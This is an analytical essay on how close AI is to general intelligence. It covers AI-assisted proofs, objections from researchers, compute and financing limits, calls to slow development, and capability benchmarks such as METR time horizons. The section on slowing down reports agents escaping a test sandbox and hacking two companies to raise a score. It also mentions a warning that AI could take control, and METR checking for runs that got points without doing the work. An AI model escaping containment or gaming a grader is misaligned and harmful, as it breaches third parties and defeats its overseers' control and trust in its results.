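The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for a moving fluid can break down, with smooth motion becoming infinitely fast in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution, and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the argument over credit that followed. Patel says the model worked for 88 hours. But Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with heavy use of AI. According to the programmer Simon Willison, they learned that OpenAI's team was taking a similar approach to theirs, and Buckmaster publicly objected to the company's behavior. How original the AI's work was depends a good deal on who chose the approach, since that may have been the hardest part. This makes Navier–Stokes a less clean test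 of originality than the Jacobian conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states where the zeta function equals zero, which controls how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error of the standard estimate to about 1.1 million. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from definitions and earlier results.

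Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out that people still had to check that the code proved the right statement. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that it did. Volunteers had written the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem in Alpöge's code. Several proof-checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

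By Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search for a proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that AGI would not have needed the mathematician.

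Marcus is probably right about this proof, but new results don't always take that much guidance. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a report that most came from a single prompt. In a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal accuse AI companies of harming mathematics by using its open problems as a benchmark, but they also accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields".

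The claim that such systems can't discover anything new is therefore false in any ordinary sense of "discover". One can still argue about whether the result counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must give people insight, and so far this one gives very little. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". That is a serious complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians, but an AI still discovered something nobody had known.

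The results also give reason not to read much into a failure. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but produced a different result about the zeta function, which Anthropic called an unintended byproduct. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than before, but a solution came three months later.

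### Ord's argument that mathematics is more than proof

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that mathematicians do more than prove things, and that the part AI has mastered may not be the deepest. The essay dates from August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and then much of the routine manipulation of formulas, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord expects the same to happen when proof is automated. He thinks AI has shown little ability to do two other parts of the work, choosing questions and opening new fields.

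A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still need a way to choose which statements to try. Ord points out that more possible statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them in order would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out. Quickly judging each statement's importance wouldn't help, because there are too many to check. People somehow arrive at good questions without generating the bad ones.

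Ord thinks new fields are even more valuable because they let people ask questions they could not have put into words before. Nobody could ask about expected value or variance until probability theory existed. Ord adds that many such ideas needed little prior knowledge. Someone could have explained curved or four-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing figures in the sand, but nobody thought of either for two thousand years.

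The counting argument is weaker than it looks. The number of possible proofs also grows very quickly with length, and AI systems find proofs without going through them all, so a vast number of possibilities cannot by itself put good questions out of reach. Writing a long proof even requires asking good smaller questions along the way. The difference between proving theorems and asking good questions lies in training, a point Ord makes more briefly. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but no program can check whether a question was worth asking, so there is no obvious way to reward a model for asking good ones. Ord claims only that there is very little evidence either way about whether AI can do this.

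Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, so a great deal is possible without that skill. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the limitation makes AI unimportant, but it does not remove the limitation.

The Riemann proof could have answered Ord's objection, because Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians value the problem partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains such ideas. One number theorist remarked that it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which sounds more like connecting existing ideas than inventing new ones. Ord's objection would no longer hold if mathematicians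 adopted a concept or question that an AI had proposed unprompted and were still building on it years later.

Other mathematicians emphasize understanding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If that is also true of machines, a system that cannot explain its answers may have trouble finding the next good question.

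### Work that no program can grade

Ord's point about training applies beyond mathematics. Reinforcement learning depends on a grader that can score a huge number of attempts. For a proof or a computer program, the grader can itself be a program that is fast, cheap to run and hard to fool. But it may take years to find out whether a company chose the right strategy, and even then nobody knows what the alternative would have brought. If models learn only what graders can score, they should become very good at checkable tasks and stay mediocre at the rest. The theorem prover that cannot run an office fits this prediction well.

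Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used to make a related argument against any system that writes one fragment after another. If each fragment has even a small chance of being a fatal error, long answers are almost bound to fail. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 fragments would be free of errors about once in 22,000 attempts. A 17-million-line proof shows that this reasoning is flawed, probably because it assumes that errors are permanent. A model can detect a mistake and go back, and Lean rejects bad steps. The argument still has some force where nothing outside the model catches the mistake.

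Skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). That would leave out a lot of office work. Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

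In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark, but a gap between practice and reality keeps it from becoming as good at other things. Millidge thinks this is unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, adds that models can't check their own work well enough. He says each new model looks like AGI at first, then starts to feel dumb after about a month of use.

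Developers can also use one model to grade another against written criteria. This extends training to essays and business plans, but the model may learn to score well with the grader without producing better work. The objection is weaker than it was, but it still stands. The best test would be for experts to judge legal advice, business plans or lesson plans without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and then to judge the results a year or two later. If successive models improved at such work about as fast as at mathematics, the objection would no longer hold.

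### The number of examples a model needs

Models also learn from far more material than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion fragments of text, roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by the early teens. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his account of intelligence on this difference. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. On this view, a system that has many skills but needed a huge number of examples to learn each one may not be very intelligent, and it will fail when it meets something new.

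Chollet's ARC test consists of small puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples. Language models did badly on it for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version, at great expense. Chollet called this a real advance but not AGI, and said AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His group has since published harder versions, including games whose rules the player has to discover.

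Supporters of scaling have two replies. One is that pretraining corresponds to evolution and upbringing together, and that a finished model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its context window. The other is that inefficiency may not matter much, because a company pays to train a model once and can then run millions of copies. The second reply works well for mathematics, because a model can practice on as many problems as a company can afford to run, with a proof checker grading each attempt. It doesn't work for tasks where few examples exist and nobody can simulate more, such as handling the first outbreak of an unknown disease.

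The original claim, that these systems can't infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, has not held up. The broader claim, about how efficiently they learn, is still open. One could settle it by giving models and human beginners the same unfamiliar job, instructions and hours of practice, and seeing which group improves faster.

### Learning on the job

A new employee improves over months on the job, but a language model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed afterward. Anything the model learns while working therefore has to fit into its context window or its notes. Its parameters could in principle be updated as it works, but networks that train on new material tend to lose some of what they learned before. AAAI's panel counted this lack of continual learning among the main shortcomings of current systems, along with weak long-term planning and the lack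 of a humanlike memory for events.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more fundamental version of this objection in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen if it acts, and that it has no goal in the world, so it cannot learn when things turn out differently than expected. Sutton expects a new kind of system that learns continually from experience to replace language models. His position is a little awkward for believers in scaling, who often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use more computation win in the long run.

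Reinforcement learning answers part of this objection, because a model that tries to prove a theorem finds out whether it succeeded. But this learning happens in the developer's training runs and normally stops before the model reaches its users. Better notes, longer context windows and the release of a new model every few months partly make up for that. It isn't clear that these are enough, as the forgotten orders at the Stockholm café showed. The Riemann proof isn't strong evidence against the objection, because Alpöge was there throughout the months of work to remember what had failed and decide what to try next.

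Millidge named unsolved continual learning and poor generalization as the default technical explanation for why superintelligence could fail to arrive by 2036. The lack of continual learning is probably the strongest remaining objection, because so many jobs depend on that ability. A fair test would put an agent in an ordinary job for six months, with no engineer tidying its notes, and compare its mistakes in the first and last months. If the agent improved about as much as a new employee does, the objection would be much weaker.

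### Models of the physical world

LeCun's main objection today is that language models don't understand the physical world. He wants networks to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, and in particular what different actions would lead to. Someone who sees a glass slide off a table can't predict where each splinter will land but knows that the glass will probably break. Networks would learn to make such predictions from video, by forecasting an abstract summary of the scene instead of every detail. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build such systems.

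He has also tried to show how little information text contains. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 10^15 bytes, some fifty times as much data as all the text used to train a large model. By this measure, children learn less efficiently than a count of words suggests. But the comparison supports his point less strongly than he suggests, because most of those bytes are repetitive, and children who are born blind learn to speak and reason well without them.

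The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's report emphasizes learning through action. Text leaves out the mundane knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and video shows only which events occur together. An agent that can push things and see what happens can learn what causes what. Yet the chapter says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots that match people.

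The objection matters a great deal for HLMI, which includes physical work. It matters for AGI only where thinking depends on a feel for physical things, as when an engineer sees that a wrench won't reach a part. Researchers could test this by showing people and models videos of unfamiliar mechanisms and asking what would happen if someone removed a certain piece. If models trained mainly on text did as well as people, LeCun would be wrong about AGI, even if robots still needed the kind of network he is building.

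## What could stop or delay development

Even if present methods can produce AGI, companies need enough chips, electricity and money to apply them on the necessary scale, and governments have to allow it. Chalmers set such obstacles aside with the phrase "absent defeaters". Someone who calls AGI certain can't set them aside, because one permanent obstacle would prove them wrong. An obstacle that lasts ten years could make a dated forecast wrong.

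### Dettmers's argument from the physics of chips

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues that forecasters treat computation as an abstract idea and forget that it happens in physical machines. Dettmers, an expert on running large models on modest hardware, does not oppose AI, and a later post on the same blog recommends that agents write more than 90% of all code and text.

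A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and Dettmers says the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. This is why processors keep a small, fast store of data beside the arithmetic units and larger, slower stores farther away. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed for arithmetic but have helped much less with moving data, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Engineers could easily build a chip that does ten quintillion operations a second, but they couldn't supply it with numbers fast enough to make it useful.

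According to Dettmers, the graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as faster memory and storing each number in fewer bits (16, then 8, then 4). Dettmers expects that in 2026 or 2027 the industry will run out of better ways to connect chips into racks and data centers.

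Each further step in AI performance takes several times the resources of the last one. Under the scaling law for loss, even a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss only a little. While chips improved exponentially, companies could keep making progress at a fairly steady cost. Without those improvements, the cost grows exponentially, and Dettmers concluded that the world had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

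The figures published since then mostly count against the claim about chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. Dettmers could answer that the improvement came in spurts, as it would if it came from a series of one-off features. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

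Moving data does not appear to be becoming a tighter bottleneck for AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an index of how much work the world's chips can do when running AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the bottleneck were tightening, we would expect the capacity to run agents to grow more slowly than plain computing capacity.

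Dan Fu, who leads work on chip software at the company Together AI, replied to Dettmers that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that the best training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that today's models were trained on older chips. That is true, but using chips fully would not sustain growth for long. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, and developers now increase training compute that much every year. Use is also low partly because chips stand idle while they wait for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers, The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that agents could already help write the low-level programs that control GPUs, which are among the hardest programs to write. If so, using chips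 more fully may get easier.

The first of Dettmers's two years is now over. Since September 2024, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year, while training compute has grown about fivefold a year. As Dettmers says, progress is linear while resources grow exponentially. But over roughly the same period, models went from failing at high-school competition problems to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, so linear progress on an index can correspond to large gains in what models can do.

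Even a complete halt in chip improvement would not show that AGI will never happen. Dettmers's definition of AGI includes physical work, and part of the argument is that data for training robots cost too much to collect, which doesn't matter for AGI that only does cognitive work. Dettmers also points out that small companies with few chips have come close to the best models through better research, which could continue after a halt. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the power supply of a one-gigawatt data center could run 50 million of them. Dettmers argues that human brains can't get bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food for two bigger brains, but that limit doesn't apply to a machine with its own power station.

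### How long training compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and wrote in a November 2026 update that the trends behind this growth "appear set to continue through 2030". Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while better chips have contributed a factor of only about 1.5 a year. If chips stopped improving, companies would have to increase their spending fivefold a year to keep up the pace.

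Some of the extra money has paid for longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by about 1.4 times a year, and that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, since a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. The leading developers will probably reach nine months around 2027. Without longer runs, the computing power used in training would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* explains that developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several data centers. But the computing power of all AI chips sold grows only about 2.5 times a year, and a leading training run can grow faster than that only for a while, by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

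Electricity is the next constraint. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity for a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites now draw about a gigawatt. If the doubling continued, the largest site would need almost 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about 6% of the average electricity use of the United States. A gigawatt site takes around two years to build, so those needed in 2028 have to be under construction soon.

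A 2024 study by Epoch AI, which the website Longterm Wiki reproduces, estimated how large training runs could become by 2030. It considered power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays inside data centers, and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by then, some 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. The largest run that Epoch AI had identified by early 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If runs kept growing fivefold a year from there, they would reach 2 × 10^29 in less than four years, during 2029. The present pace could therefore probably continue for two or three more years, but it looks hard to sustain through the end of the decade.

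Text may run short at about the same time. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have published about 300 trillion usable fragments of text, twenty times what Llama 3 trained on. Under the 2022 scaling law, five times the compute calls for about 2.2 times the data, so that supply would last less than four years, until around 2028. The estimate is very uncertain, and developers can work around a shortage by training on images and video or by using reinforcement learning, where models produce their own practice material. Reinforcement learning works best for tasks a program can grade, so a shortage of text would probably hurt other tasks more.

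These limits would slow growth, perhaps from fivefold a year to twofold or threefold, but none would stop it altogether. Forecasts that depend on compute would move some years later.

### What happens if the money runs out

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. If that spending kept tripling every year, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and about $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of what the United States now produces in a year. Spending on compute can't grow this fast for long unless AI starts to earn money on a similar scale.

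For now, much of the money for data centers is borrowed. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. A broader count of AI debt had already reached about $450 billion by the start of October (Dina, *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 2026). The Bank expects the industry to need still more in 2027.

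The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer, so trouble spreads quickly. The Bank thinks stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to reach others, though it doesn't predict a crash.

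Falling share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money, so they order fewer chips and build fewer data centers. According to the Bank of England, investors had repeatedly changed their minds since July about how much AI companies will earn. Worries about those companies had recently brought share prices down sharply, as Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reports, but shares still looked expensive by some measures.

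A crash could cause a long delay. If it froze training budgets at their present level while chips kept improving by 49% a year, a hundredfold increase in training compute would take eleven and a half years, compared with just under three at the present pace.

A crash in AI investment would destroy much less than it seemed to. The chips and buildings would still be there, and creditors would sell them cheaply. Researchers would still know how to train models and could keep looking for methods that need less compute. Many telephone and internet companies went bankrupt after the crash of 2000, but other companies later used their cables. A crash would rule out AGI only if investors permanently abandoned a technology that already brings in billions of dollars, and it's hard to see why they would unless the technology had stopped improving.

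### Slowing down on purpose

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training because of the incident, and that Altman then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives were among the signers.

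MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the letter asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees wanted to make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary, but they didn't ask for one yet.

They turned to the government because of the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing. But each gains by racing if its rival slows down, and loses customers by slowing down if its rival races, so both race. A law that binds both companies changes these incentives. Karpf (2026) argues similarly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. Karpf also doubts that the head of the company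 winning the race should set the pace.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The most concrete idea in Part 2 is that a company that develops a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.

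Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's model. If the waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in force throughout. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would add only two or three days of delay. These are medians of very wide distributions, but they suggest Amodei's proposal would hardly change a forecast given in years.

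A pause could change the timeline a great deal. Lifland argues that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, so reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. The United States isn't far enough ahead of China to pause alone for that long, so it needs an agreement. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the offer is serious. Under this plan, if China refused, American companies would resume research but go as slowly as they could without falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, also wants a pause and thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months.

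Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei says the American lead over China is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland could accept that and still want a treaty, because the two mainly disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe, and a lead long enough for a three-month delay isn't long enough for a ten-year one.

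Restraint could also come from people who aren't thinking about AGI. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that a proposed moratorium on new data centers was "going mainstream" among House Democrats in July 2026. The moratorium would slow AI development whatever its supporters' reasons.

### Have people ever held back a technology?

Human cloning is a good counterexample to the claim, often made by opponents of a pause in AI development, that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long. In 1996 scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult ewe's cell, and many countries soon banned the cloning of people. Thirty years later there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. The restraint has lasted without a binding worldwide treaty or even a federal ban in the United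 States.

But few people want a cloned child, and the method is dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts. A country that bans cloning loses nothing if its neighbor allows it, but one that gave up AGI alone might lose a great deal of money and military power. Cloning shows that the world can hold back from a technology for decades when hardly anyone has a strong reason to pursue it.

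Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, because both companies and governments wanted it badly. It still fell far short of what experts expected. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast about 1,000 reactors in the country by 2000, but there were 104. Rising costs, stricter rules and public opposition, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, ended most new construction. Germany went further and closed its last reactors in 2023.

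The comparison with nuclear power fails in two ways. First, electricity companies could give up reactors fairly easily because they could burn coal and gas instead. Second, opponents of nuclear power slowed the spread of a machine that already existed. Germany could give up its reactors while France and China kept building them, but a ban in one country would not stop a company elsewhere from creating AGI. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence about how widely people might use AGI than about whether they will build it.

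A ban on AGI would in one way be easier to enforce than a ban on cloning, because a cloning laboratory fits into an ordinary building, while a leading training run needs chips from a handful of factories and a data center that draws as much power as a city. This advantage shrinks as chips improve. If they keep improving by 49% a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $19 million in ten years, even without better methods. A ban would have to cover smaller and smaller data centers or stop chips from improving. A pause of a few years is much easier to imagine than a ban that lasts for generations, but it would only delay AGI, not prevent it.

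## How AI compares with people on cognitive tasks today

How close AI is to matching people depends heavily on the test. Testers can give a model and a person the same exam and compare their scores, or measure how long a task has to be before the model usually fails at it. They can also ask professionals whether finished work is as good as a colleague's or whether a client would pay for it. By late 2026 the best models beat most experts at many technical exams, yet when one research group tried six of them on its own office work, none did a single task as well as the group expects of an employee.

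### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known comparison with people is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and times them. They have about five years' experience on average. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
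2. The model attempts the same tasks, six times each, with broadly the same instructions and tools. A program scores the attempts, and staff check for runs in which the model got the points without doing the work.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

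The curve has the form

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 paper, 80% time horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% ones, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% time horizon of one hour would do about this well:

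| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 20 hours | 7% |

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the time an AI can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. A 50% time horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task must be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

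METR notes that the people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and that someone who knew the project would often be faster. So a model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day. The tasks also come almost entirely from computing. In other fields, METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by factors of hundreds or thousands across all paid work.

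### A work week, give or take

When METR introduced the measure in early 2025, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The increase from 50 minutes to 40 hours is nearly fiftyfold and took less than two years. If the 80% time horizon is still a fifth of the 50% one, it is now about one working day.

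METR notes in the full title of its update that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". To measure a model's ability, testers need some tasks it can do and some it can't, and they are running out of tasks that the best models can't do. Understanding AI reports that this happened in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). David Rein of METR warned that the group meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

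By May, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. In September, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, relying partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

Harder tasks are expensive to add. To time three people on a month-long task, METR would have to pay each of them for a month, and some might fail. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, 31 tasks were at least eight hours long, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The November collection contains much longer tasks, and Faisal notes that most of its human times are also estimates.

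The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varying the assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the time horizons were less certain. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a time horizon of a "work week" could really be anything from two days to more than two weeks. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

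Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of task length. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Lengthening the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This complicates extending the trend into the future.

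METR's update also includes tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving at this kind of work. Faisal reports that METR rated the best design, by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". But the update has far too few such tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them.

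### Work that people are paid for

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, compares finished work by people and AI rather than timing people. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs and completed each one themselves. The tasks include drafting a legal brief and a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare the human's work with the AI's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons.

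On GDPval, AI had reached the level of experts by the end of 2025. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that the economic effects remained small, so GDPval did not turn out to be an early warning of automation. Each GDPval task comes with full instructions and the files it requires, and the AI delivers its work once. GDPval therefore doesn't test other things office workers often have to do, such as finding out what the boss wants, asking a colleague for a missing figure and revising a draft.

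The choice of occupations in GDPval is also disputed. OpenAI took them from the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because AI will affect some fields far more than others. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields they consider the most valuable for advanced AI, such as chip design, finance and law, and omits government and real estate. Their selection is sensible for a company deciding which model to buy, but a broad one is better for judging how close AI is to AGI, since AGI has to handle ordinary occupations too.

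The Remote Labor Index is a much harder test. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, its accompanying files and the finished work the client paid for. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

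In October 2025, the best agent matched a freelancer's work on 2.5% of the projects. Among the failures, about 46% were below professional quality and about 36% were incomplete or badly put together, with some overlap. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a client would still be better off with the freelancer on most projects. The index covers only work that a client can describe in a brief and receive as files. It leaves out jobs that are mainly about dealing with other people, and it doesn't count the time a client would spend finding out which projects the AI had failed.

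### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

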